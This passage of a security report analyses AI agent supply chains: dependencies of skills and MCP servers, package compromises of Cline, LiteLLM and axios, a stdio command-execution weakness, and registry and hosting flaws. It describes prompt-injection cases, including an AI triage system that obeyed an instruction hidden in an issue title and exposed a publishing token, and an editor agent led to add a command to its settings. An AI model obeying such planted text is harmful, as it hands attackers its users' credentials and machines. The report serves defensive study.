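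## What skills and tool servers inherit from their dependencies

The tools in a chain also have dependencies. The quarterly-report skill in the first section brought in another skill, a database server and two packages, and whoever installed it had to trust all four. In 2026, researchers measured such dependencies across more than a million public skills, using metrics that others had developed for npm.

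### How an agent's dependency graph differs from npm's

In npm's dependency graph, every node is a package and every arrow is a dependency declared in a manifest. An agent's graph includes skills, packages and outside services such as MCP servers, and each of these passes on something different to whatever depends on it.

| Dependency | What it passes on | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | Instructions, often with scripts | When the agent loads the skill and the model follows it |
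| A package | Code | During installation, or when a program calls it |
| An outside service | Tool descriptions and replies | When the host puts them in front of the model |

An npm installer fetches every dependency listed in a package's manifest. A skill may state a dependency only in a sentence, such as an instruction to check the totals with the spreadsheet skill, and the agent that reads it during a task may or may not act on it. In a dependency graph, a link between two skills therefore shows only that an agent using one might load the other.

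The sentence may not identify a particular skill. npm allows only one package per name, but Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, and nearly all of the skills that share a name have different contents.

Applications record their links to MCP servers in equally varied ways. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but developers have not settled on a common name for it. With an ordinary library, a programmer's code determines which functions run and when, whereas the model chooses which of an MCP server's tools to call. Only 37.2% of the applications required a person's approval before the model ran a tool.

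*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a dependency graph that also lists the abilities each version of a skill needs when it runs. An installer could then reject a skill that needs more than the user's policy allows. Ordinary package managers have no equivalent, and few skills even declare their dependencies yet.

### Finding dependencies that nobody declared

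To map these dependencies, Jia and colleagues built a program that works in three stages:

1. It collects possible dependencies from a skill's metadata, instructions and scripts.
2. It weighs the evidence for each one. An installation command is enough to establish a dependency on a package. A package name mentioned in passing counts only if the package exists and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. For skills, the program compares repositories and file paths as well as names.
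3. It repeats the process for every skill and package it has found, keeping a list of skills already visited so that it doesn't go round in circles.

The program does not trace the dependencies of services. If a skill needs an MCP server, the graph includes the server but not the packages the server is built on, so the totals leave out part of what an agent inherits.

Two researchers checked the program by labelling 500 skills by hand, which gave 1,586 dependencies. The program found 98% of them (its recall), and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result:

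2 × 0.92 × 0.98 ÷ (0.92 + 0.98) = 0.95

A language model given the same job scored 0.52. Existing tools for listing a program's packages scored 0.25 at best, mainly because they don't look for skills or services. On another 100 skills with dependencies three to five levels deep, the new program again scored 0.95.

These results are good, but the program's precision may be lower on the full collection. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include plenty of each kind of dependency. Most skills in the full collection have none, so the program has more chances to report one by mistake.

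### What 1.43 million skills depend on

Jia and colleagues then ran the program on 1,434,046 skills, or 87.4% of those that the SkillsMP registry listed on 6 June 2026.

| Direct dependency on | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

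Only 1.40% of skills have a metadata field that could be used to declare a dependency. Anyone relying on those fields would miss at least 96% of the skills that have dependencies. Nearly every skill has a name and a description, but only 20.12% include a version number.

A small share of components have most of the dependents, as in npm. The Gini coefficient is 0.925 for dependencies on skills and 0.944 for dependencies on packages, compared with 0.87 for npm. These figures suggest that dependencies are even more concentrated among skills than in npm, but the comparison is rough. The npm figure dates from 2017, and Jia and colleagues don't specify whether they included components with no dependents, which would raise the coefficient. The most-used components are also less dominant than the coefficients might suggest, since the top 20 skills account for 14.12% of all dependencies on skills,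 and the top 20 packages for about 8.8% of those on packages.

### One skill that brings in 1,938 components

Most skills with dependencies inherit little. The median ratio of transitive to direct dependencies is 0.5, or one inherited component for every two direct dependencies. But the ratio rises to 23 at the 90th percentile, 130.5 at the 99th and 979 at the maximum.

The skill "windows-95-web-designer" shows how the ratio of indirect to direct dependencies gets so high. It depends directly on three other skills and no packages. Those three depend on further skills, which need packages that need more packages. The full graph contains 1,938 components, 1,754 of them packages. Excluding the three direct dependencies leaves 1,935 indirect ones, or 645 for each direct dependency. Jia and colleagues inspected skills like this one and found that many coordinate a workflow and rely on other skills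 to carry it out.

An agent using this skill would probably never load all 1,938 components, whereas an npm package with that many dependencies would install all of them. The count includes optional dependencies, and designing one web page may require only one of the three named skills. The total is best read as an upper limit on exposure, except that it omits the missing server packages.

The ratios for packages alone also need care. The highest, 1,754, equals this skill's package count, even though the skill has no direct packages. The calculation apparently treats zero direct packages as one, so some of the largest ratios are just package counts.

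Much of what skills inherit comes from the older package registries. In 71.87% of pairings between a skill and an npm package it depends on, the skill gets the package through another skill. For PyPI, the share is 73.33%. These shares are close to the four-fifths of affected Java packages that inherited Log4j indirectly. In a typical case, 1,495 skills name the npm package rimraf, which deletes folders, and another 5,160 inherit it.

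About 118,000 skills, or 22.42% of those with dependencies, get packages only through other skills. That is nearly the total number of skills that reference another skill, so a skill that reuses another seems almost always to take on packages that its own files don't list.

Some skills also form loops, in which every skill depends on every other, directly or indirectly. An attacker who changed any one skill in a loop could reach them all. Among skills with dependencies, 30.41% lead to at least one skill that is part of a loop. One suite about Bitcoin custody has 140 skills that refer to one another, so reviewing only one would leave out 139 others that an agent might load with it.

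### Copies that the graph leaves out

Developers also reuse skills by copying them, which leaves no recorded dependency between the copy and the original. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other, usually by a different author. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, the researchers traced resemblances to 6,376 more by 2,301 authors. They suggest inspecting these skills but have not shown that each contains the same flaw.

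A copy protects its owner from later malicious changes to the original, but it can also miss fixes. *Skill Constellations* (2026) found that only 20.9% of copied skills were updated to match a later edit to their source. Earlier research on ordinary code files that developers had copied found that between 47% and 84% received security fixes. The gap is partly due to what the studies counted, since developers have more reason to copy a security fix than a change of wording.

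In the same study, skills that the researchers flagged as risky reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with 41.1% if the flags had fallen on skills at random. Developers may be avoiding risky skills, or those skills may be less useful. However, when developers modified a copied skill, they added the ability to run commands more often than they removed it.

### Suspicious text and known malicious skills

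Jia and colleagues searched the skills and their dependencies for names from public reports of malicious skills and for text patterns associated with attacks.

| Warning sign | Skills affected | Affected only through dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and running outside code | 6,097 | 3,888 (64%) |
| Dangerous code | 3,342 | 2,621 (78%) |
| Prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 (65%) |
| Sending out credentials | 1,189 | 812 (68%) |
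| Exposed secrets | 577 | 377 (65%) |
| Backdoors and similar commands | 454 | 273 (60%) |
| Name of a reported malicious skill | 194 | 26 (13%) |

For each of the six text patterns, 60% to 78% of affected skills had the pattern only in a dependency, so a reviewer who read just the skill's own file would have missed it.

These are text matches, however, and most have not been confirmed as attacks. A guide that warns agents about prompt injection may contain the same phrases as an attack, and an ordinary installation command may look like an attempt to run outside code. The matches are also not independent. In one case, 47 skills reached the same flagged skill, 44 of them only through dependencies, so one harmless command could add dozens of skills to the totals. Even counting these false alarms, the prompt-injection pattern affects only about one skill in a thousand.

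The figure for known malicious skills is 26 of the 194 affected skills, or 13.40%. The paper at one point describes this as 13.40% of skills, but the 194 are about one in 7,400 of the collection. Because so many skills share names, some of the 194 may be unaffected skills that have the same name as an affected one. Manual checks did confirm that some known malicious skills were still in circulation. One repository contained copies of two of them, which other skills could depend on, and Jia and colleagues notified the developers.

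Twenty-nine skills were linked to an MCP server with a reported vulnerability or known malicious behaviour, and 27 of them were linked only through their dependencies. One of these servers was postmark-mcp, which security researchers had already identified as malicious.

Even a benign service can add to the risk, because it gives an agent more abilities. Of the 3,566 skills with access to code repositories or issue trackers, 2,600 (73%) inherited that access from their dependencies. Someone checking whether an agent can read untrusted text, reach private data and send that data out therefore has to check the abilities each skill inherits as well as those listed in its description.

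### What MCP servers were built on in 2025

The skills graph stops at services, so it does not show the servers' own dependencies. Guo and colleagues examined the declared dependencies of 8,060 MCP servers collected between July and September 2025.

| Main language | Servers | Share | Libraries that many of them use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4,433 | 55.0% | zod, axios |
| Python | 3,087 | 38.3% | pydantic, requests |
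| Go | 331 | 4.1% | grpc, yaml.v3 |
| Java | 126 | 1.6% | Spring |
| Rust | 76 | 0.9% | serde |

The Zod and pydantic libraries check that incoming data has the expected form, which makes some attacks harder. In Go and Rust servers, programmers more often have to write these checks themselves. The Axios and requests libraries fetch data over the web.

Guo and colleagues call this a monoculture and warn that one flaw in Spring, a large Java framework, could affect a large fraction of MCP servers. Spring dominates among the Java servers, but there are only 126 of them, so even a flaw that affected them all would affect only 1.6% of the total. A flaw in a popular JavaScript or Python library could affect far more. Still, sharing a language connects servers much less than sharing a library does, because a flaw in a library such as axios doesn't affect JavaScript servers that don't use it.

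Developers had updated 40.9% of the servers within the previous 90 days and another 37.2% within the previous year, but had left 21.9% untouched for longer. It is unclear why so many of these remained, since the researchers' filter should have removed projects with no changes for 12 months. Abandoned servers were probably even more common among the listings the filter removed. A fresh installation of an inactive project may still pick up newer versions of its dependencies, so the project doesn't necessarily have old flaws.

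A search of the servers' code found that about half of them (4,095) used at least one function that an attacker could misuse, such as one that runs system commands or contacts another computer. Elsewhere the paper gives a share of 11.2%, without explaining the difference. Many servers need such functions to work. A weather server, for instance, has to contact a weather service.

About four-fifths of the client applications in the same study supported only one server connection. The paper also describes the remaining fifth as interacting with more than one listed server, which isn't quite the same as supporting more than one connection, so the count may partly reflect which connections were documented. A limit of one connection prevents an attacker from using one server's text to misuse another server's tools, but the client is still exposed to the packages its one server depends on.

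### Three package compromises that reached agent tools

In February and March 2026, attackers published malicious or unauthorised versions of three packages that agents or their tools use. Prompt injection appears to have contributed to only one of these incidents, the one involving Cline, a coding agent in the November 2025 comparison of seven hosts.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent that the user had not asked for. The release was available for about eight hours and changed nothing else in the program, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is a legitimate project.

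The advisory doesn't explain how the attacker got the token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an explanation from the blog grith.ai. Cline's developers used an AI system to sort incoming issue reports, and the attacker hid an instruction in the title of one report. The system followed the instruction, which gave the attacker access to the token. About 4,000 downloads followed, though some may have been repeats on the same machine.

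If that account is right, the attack combined the strengths of prompt injection and ordinary malware. The injection let the attacker gain access through text that anyone could submit, and it had to succeed only once. After that, the unauthorised release was ordinary code that ran on each machine that installed it, with no further injection needed.

The second incident involved LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two versions to PyPI that stole passwords and other credentials. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran when building releases. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so their system took in a compromised one. A dependency graph built from LiteLLM's manifest would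 not include Trivy, because LiteLLM's users never install it.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) gives the first public account of the discovery. One of the company's engineers was running an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malware then made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. The theft might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the ways people could have received the package without choosing it. Users of the official LiteLLM container image were safe because it pinned its dependencies.

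The published figures for duration and scale conflict. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. It puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes, after both shorter periods would have ended. PyPI imposed the quarantine and should know when it began, but Hnyk also used PyPI's download data, so the difference remains unexplained.

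PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations accepted new versions automatically. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed.

A week later, attackers compromised axios, the web library that many MCP servers use. According to the maintainer's account, quoted in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attackers kept up the deception for about two weeks. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing imitation of its Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. Installing the "update" gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

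The attackers published the first malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users began reporting the problem at about 01:00, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. A collaborator contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first was published. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) describes the effects as worldwide. The attack came soon after the LiteLLM incident, but Datadog Security Labs (2026) considers the two unrelated because the attackers used different methods.

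Jia and colleagues later found 3,413 skills that depend on axios, 98% of them only indirectly. This figure includes skills that use any version of axios and was collected more than two months after npm removed the malicious ones, so it doesn't show how many victims there were. The researchers also found skills that had inherited instructions to install axios without specifying a version. An agent that followed such an instruction during those three hours could have installed the malicious release, even if nobody had tampered with the skill and the model had behaved as its user wanted.

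## Whether a dominant protocol is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose fault or compromise affects a large part of a system at once. MCP looks like one because it underlies far more agent tools than axios does, but a protocol is a document, so it cannot crash. If the MCP project's website went offline, agents would go on calling their tools. Attackers could compromise axios because it is a package, and anyone with its maintainer's credentials can publish a new version, but there is no account they could hijack to push a malicious copy of MCP to every agent.

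MCP can still concentrate risk in a design rule that every implementation follows, in official libraries that many developers reuse, and in defaults that few people change. All three contributed to the weakness that the security company OX Security described in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026.

### What OX Security found

Clutch Security reported that 86% of MCP servers run on developers' own machines, according to Practical DevSecOps. The host starts each local server as a separate program, using a command stored in the host's settings, and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio).

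The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive, even if the program it starts is not an MCP server. In that case the connection fails, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run commands on the machine. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX did this on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

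OX's headline figures are much larger, at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the server figure is a count of machines. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* puts it at 7,374, found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A stdio server has no network address of its own, so the search probably found applications that can start one, such as the agent-building tool LangFlow, which had 915 publicly accessible copies.

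The 200,000 figure is an extrapolation, as VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out, and is about 27 times the number OX found. The 150 million figure appears to be the sum of three that flyingpenguin lists: 73 million downloads of MCP's Python library, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a popular kit for building servers. Since LiteLLM and FastMCP both build on the Python library, one installation may be counted more than once. None of these figures measures how many systems let an outsider change the settings, which an attacker must be able to do.

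### An inherited flaw or expected behaviour

OX Security considers the weakness a design flaw, not a coding mistake. The official libraries for all ten supported programming languages start local servers in the same way, so developers who build on any of them inherit the exposure, often without knowing it. OX asked Anthropic for four changes:

- Start servers only from a fixed manifest, not from an arbitrary command.
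- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers switch on a mode marked as dangerous before they use commands with changeable parts.
- Have marketplaces require manifests signed by verified developers.

Anthropic declined them all. In a reply quoted by flyingpenguin, the company called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said it believed the design was a secure default. LangChain and FastMCP, whose software builds on MCP, responded similarly. LangChain said application developers were responsible for checking untrusted input.

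According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy, installing a local server means running somebody's program, and a malicious program can do harm without any flaw in MCP. The policy warns that stdio is not a sandbox, so people who want to limit what a server can do have to isolate it themselves.

Anthropic is right that hosts need to start programs, and a library can't reliably tell a legitimate command from a hostile one. But the policy's argument covers a server that the user chose to run, and in most of OX's cases an outsider supplied the command without the user choosing anything. Anthropic says the application should have checked the command. That is reasonable for one application but less reasonable for hundreds, because some developers will forget to check and others will check badly.

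Flowise, another agent-building tool, did check. It allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters, and OX still got past the filter. flyingpenguin treats this as proof that developers cannot carry the responsibility. It also weakens one of OX's own proposals, because a central list of blocked programs could fail in the same way as Flowise's filter. (Both critics have something to sell or promote: OX offers protection against the flaw, and flyingpenguin's author built a competing way to run agents.)

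The proposed dangerous mode looks like the best of the four. It would alert developers that they were passing outside input to something that runs commands, though it would not stop a determined attacker. It would also break some existing applications, but npm accepted similar breakage when it turned installation scripts off by default. Anthropic's only reported change was to its security documentation, which now advises caution with stdio.

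### Libraries that pass on their omissions

A developer can implement MCP without the official libraries, as Majeed and colleagues note, but many use them because they save a lot of work. Any check missing from a library will also be missing from every server and client built on it, unless the developer adds it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, checked whether the official Python and TypeScript libraries enforce each rule in the specification. Their program compared the limits in the specification's machine-readable part with the checks in each library. For rules written in prose, a language model looked for code that failed to enforce them. The researchers then reviewed the possible failures, using test programs where possible, and confirmed 13 unenforced rules in Python and 19 in TypeScript. For example, one rule limits a setting to values between 0 and 1, but the Python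 library accepted 1001.

Sun and colleagues also sent two malformed web addresses to 32 public servers whose operators had agreed to the test. The specification forbids both, but all 32 servers accepted them. So the omissions reach running servers, and developers do not seem to be making up for them. Sun and colleagues did not show that the omissions let an attacker do anything harmful, and an out-of-range preference probably would not.

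The project's own conformance tests missed all of these gaps, and both libraries passed all 42 checks that applied to them. A shared test suite can therefore give thousands of developers the same false assurance.

A shared library also gives researchers one place to report a flaw. Sun and colleagues privately reported their findings to the maintainers, who could correct each omission once for everyone who later updates. Under the project's security policy, when maintainers receive a report about one official library, they check the others for the same problem so that they can release the fixes together. But the libraries are also the part of MCP most like axios, because someone who stole publishing access to the Python library could send malicious code to a large share of new installations.

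### Defaults, and whether injection can reach the weakness

OX found a way to run commands, not a form of prompt injection. An injection can exploit it only if text the agent reads can end up in the settings for local servers. Cantina, a security company, found the same condition behind several recent disclosures, in which untrusted input shaped the configuration and the host then started a program with the developer's privileges.

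OX's list of affected products suggests that injection is one of the less common routes.

| How the attacker's input gets in | Products | Patched, according to OX |
|---|---|---|
| Through the application's web interface | 6 | 1 |
| Through settings submitted by a logged-in user | 1 | 1 |
| By getting around a list of allowed commands | 1 | 0 |
| By tampering with network traffic | 1 | 1 |
| Through prompt injection | 1 | 0 |

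Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, was open to prompt injection. A hidden instruction could get the agent to add a command to the editor's settings, and the command then ran without any action by the user. OX Security also rates Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but an attack on any of them needs some user action. Cursor's developers replied that users must accept any edit to the settings file, and Copilot showed an explicit warning in OX's tests.

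All of these hosts follow the same protocol, so the difference comes from their defaults. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* therefore describes the finding as narrower than OX's headline implies. An approval step is only a partial defence, since people may click through it, but it prevents an injection from succeeding entirely unseen.

MCP's default on authentication has a wider effect. The protocol's first version did not require remote servers to check who was calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools. Later versions added rules for authorization, but a server can still operate without it. *Exposed by Design* cites a scan of 7,973 public servers, most of which did not use OAuth, the usual standard for granting an application limited access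 through a token instead of a password. Some of the servers without OAuth may have used another kind of credential or offered only public information, so fewer may have been wrongly open.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The foundation's members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OX first contacted Anthropic about the flaw on 7 January 2026, after the donation, and Anthropic still answered. Foundation ownership makes it harder for one company to abandon the standard or change it to suit its own interests, but it doesn't reduce the number of products that follow the same rules.

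The authorization rules have changed in every version since the first. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the changes. The last column below comes from *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, for which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted servers in the official registry in November 2026 and asked to use the November 2025 version.

| Version | Main change to authorization | Servers that answered with this version |
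|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | 17 |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth | 103 |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one particular server | 65 |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves | 338 |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service sent a reply | Not part of this test |

About 35% of the 523 servers that responded used a protocol version older than the one requested. A server on an old version may still be well protected, because its developers can add stricter checks than the protocol requires.

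The July 2026 check matters more as agents connect to more servers. Each server may use a different login service, and a malicious service can try to trick the client into handing over a login code that an honest service issued. Clients must now compare the issuer's name with the one they expect. The release candidate announcement describes this kind of attack as more prevalent in MCP because one client deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protection is incomplete because login services are only advised to include their names in replies. A future version is expected to make clients reject replies that lack a name.

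Better authorization does little to prevent prompt injection itself. An agent that follows a hidden instruction is already logged in, so its calls carry the user's valid token, and the token doesn't show whether the user or a web page prompted the call. Tokens with narrow permissions do limit what the attacker gains.

The July version may have created a new opening for attackers. It removed sessions, which used to link a series of requests to one connection. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can now issue an identifier that the model passes back each time. Kale warns, based on the design and not on reported attacks, that an injected instruction could plant one of these identifiers or get the agent to reveal it. A server can prevent misuse by checking on every request that the identifier belongs to the caller, but each developer has to remember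 to add that check. One change to a standard can therefore give thousands of developers a new security task at once.

The same version deprecated sampling, which gave attackers their highest success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, because the project now guarantees that much notice before removing anything.

### How quickly libraries and servers followed

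Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* concludes that the ecosystem adopted the new version of the protocol "almost immediately." The Model Context Protocol project froze that version on 21 May, which gave developers ten weeks to prepare. According to the project, the official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries all supported it on 28 July, and the Rust library did so in a test version. GitHub had updated its own server before the release, and Cloudflare supported the new version on the first day.

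About four weeks after the release, the researcher Sunkavalli found the new version on only 3 of the 188 listed servers that could be tested. Wang and colleagues then checked 1,000 randomly chosen registry entries in October and again in November.

| Result | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Only old versions | 499 | 400 |
| Old and new versions | 98 | 123 |
| Only the new version | 29 | 26 |
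| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among servers with identifiable versions, the share supporting only old versions fell from 79.7% to 72.9%, partly because 46 old-version servers at a single hosting provider became unreachable. Wang and colleagues could assess 422 old-version servers both times. Of these, 27 (6.4%) had added the new version, including 16 under one domain. Without that domain, the monthly rate of adding the new version was 2.7%.

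If 6.4% of the remaining servers moved every month, half would have moved after about ten months. At 2.7%, it would take about two years. One month is a weak basis for a forecast, but adoption would be gradual at either rate. According to the registry's records, at least 80 of the 499 old-version entries in October first appeared there after late August, so the old versions are not all left over from before July.

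The foundation's account and these measurements describe different groups. The foundation lists large companies, and one of their servers may handle more traffic than hundreds of obscure servers in the registry. Small operators have little reason to upgrade quickly while the old versions still work. Their delay is less of a security problem than it seems, because clients are responsible for checking the issuer's name. A fix that had to be made in the servers could take far longer.

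### One standard or many private ones

Suppose 1,000 companies each connect an agent to their tools, and any piece of connecting software has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If each company writes its own software, about 100 will be vulnerable. If they all use one library, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that none will be vulnerable and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will.

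A flaw in the shared library can do more damage and is more rewarding to exploit, because a single method works against every company. But it is also easier to find and fix, since one researcher can discover it and one release can correct it, though every company still has to install that release. With private software, somebody has to find about 100 separate flaws, and most of the companies will never have an outside expert examine their code.

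The equal 10% probably overstates the shared library's risk, because popular software gets more review. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has catalogued almost forty threats to MCP in twelve categories, and the US National Security Agency published guidance in May 2026. A company's private connector would get nothing comparable. But review helps only if somebody acts on it, and the maintainers declined to change the behaviour OX reported. A fault they regard as intended stays in every library, whereas 1,000 separate teams would probably have made different choices.

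Maloyan and Namiot's comparison of MCP with direct integrations concerns how a host handles hostile text, not how many people share a protocol, so it doesn't settle whether a dominant protocol is a single point of failure.

Evidence on rival protocols is limited. Digital Applied removed adoption shares for MCP and three alternatives from its statistics page because no comparable public data exist. One of the three, Agent2Agent, mainly connects agents to one another over a network, so it often complements MCP and doesn't need to start local programs. It would therefore avoid the weakness that OX found, but a private connector that starts programs from an editable settings file would have that weakness under any protocol. Any protocol that delivers strangers' text to a model also leaves the agent open to prompt injection. If several competitors replaced MCP, a flaw in one protocol's libraries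 would affect fewer agents, but the agents would all still be exposed to prompt injection.

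## Registries and hosting services as shared weak points

Attackers can break into registries and hosting services because, unlike protocols, these are running systems with staff, passwords and bugs. A single service may handle thousands of tools from unrelated developers. A dependency graph doesn't show that these tools share a service, because they don't need one another to work.

### The path from author to agent

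Suppose a developer named Dana writes an MCP server for booking meeting rooms. It reaches an agent in five steps:

1. Publication: Dana uploads the server as a package to npm or PyPI. If Dana runs it as a remote server instead, there is no package, only a web address.
2. Listing: Dana submits a record to the official MCP registry, with a name, a description and a pointer to the package or address. Other catalogues copy records from the registry every hour, according to the software company StackOne.
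3. Name lookup: A user or an agent searches a catalogue, picks the server and follows the pointer.
4. Installation or hosting: The user's machine downloads and runs the package, or the host connects to the remote address. Some companies run servers on behalf of developers like Dana.
5. Update: Dana releases a new version. Users of the package get it when they next update, while changes to a remote server affect everyone at once.

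| Step | Example of a failure | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An attacker steals Dana's npm account | Everyone who installs or updates Dana's packages |
| Listing | A registry flaw lets strangers publish under other people's names | Potentially many names, and the catalogues that copy them |
| Name lookup | An attacker uses a similar name or claims an abandoned one | Users and agents that follow the wrong name or an old link |
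| Hosting | An attacker breaks into the company that runs the server | Every server the company runs and every agent connected to them |
| Update | A harmless tool becomes harmful | Existing users who receive the change |

The official Model Context Protocol registry requires publishers to prove control of a GitHub account or web domain before using its name, but leaves code scanning to others. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. They rely partly on users to report these, so a harmful server may stay listed until somebody notices it.

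GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists a flaw in the registry's software that could let someone who controlled one copy of the registry get past the identity check in another copy and publish there under a GitHub user's names.

Other catalogues often check even less. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. The company reports that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, so the outcome at the remaining marketplace is unclear.

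### What one flaw at Smithery exposed

Smithery lists MCP servers and runs many of them for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in the system that prepared these servers to run. The flaw exposed a credential for Smithery's cloud provider account, and that credential had far more permissions than the system needed.

The credential gave access to 3,243 applications. Most were hosted MCP servers, and some were part of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian showed that it could run commands on a hosted server and read its incoming traffic, which included a customer's key for another service. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers.

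GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed credential on 14 June and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but didn't explain how this was checked.

An attacker with this access could have changed the servers' tool descriptions and replies to try to inject instructions into every agent that connected to them. The attacker could also have stolen customers' keys without any injection, and a model's resistance to hidden instructions would not have prevented this. GitGuardian adds that most MCP servers use long-lived keys, which keep working until somebody replaces them.

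Using servers from several developers would not have protected a customer, because the same credential controlled them all. Reviewing each server's code would not have found the problem either. But shared hosting also made the repair much faster than it was for Log4Shell, because Smithery fixed one system and no server developer had to publish a new version.

### Names and links that others can take over

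A registry that only links to code elsewhere can send users to the wrong place even if nobody has broken into the registry. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) checked for the conditions that make this possible, using 67,057 servers collected from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries mainly listed links, and 99.16% of those links led to GitHub.

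| Condition | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Link to a GitHub account that no longer exists | 212 |
| Link to the old name of a renamed GitHub account | 304 |
| GitHub token left in a public setup example | 9, of which 5 still worked |
| Group of npm packages whose names differ only in a prefix or suffix such as "-mcp" | 408 |

In the first two cases, a stranger may be able to register the unused account name and put a different server behind the old link. These cases account for 516 of 52,539 listings, or about 1%. The number open to takeover at the time was probably somewhat lower, because GitHub holds a deleted account's name for 90 days before anyone can claim it. Li and Gao measured how many listings could be taken over and did not report that attackers had taken over any of them.

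There were fewer leaked tokens, but they posed a more direct risk because a working token could let an attacker change the owner's existing code. When the researchers repeated their search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

Similar names are weaker evidence of danger. In 80.6% of the 408 groups, the packages had different maintainers, but honest developers writing servers for the same product will often choose nearly the same name. The risk is that users have no easy way to tell these developers from impostors. In *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Underhill (2026) reported impostors on skill registries claiming publisher names that could pass for someone else's.

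Li and Gao also scanned the code behind the links in the four registries and found 833 servers with exploitable flaws. The share ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so. When they checked 41 of these servers by hand, four were false alarms, so the true total may be nearer 750.

Only 18 servers had suspicious tool descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about attacks. Five contained instructions to use another tool, apparently because their developers hadn't realised that this could make an agent call the wrong one.

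A year later, in August 2026, Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found no tool poisoning (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). Allowing for chance, the rate of poisoning that the scanner could recognise was probably below 0.03%. Both searches looked for typical wording, so they could miss a carefully disguised instruction. They could also miss poisoning in a remote server, which may run different code from what its developer published.

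OX Security's October 2026 survey of remote addresses covered 15,465 servers listed in five registries and found 5,095 distinct hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service), according to *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a Hacker News article by an OX researcher. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year.

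The buyer of such a domain would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. Six out of 5,095 is a small share, and abandoned servers probably have few users left. But an attacker could take one over cheaply, without the user installing anything new.

### Changes after approval

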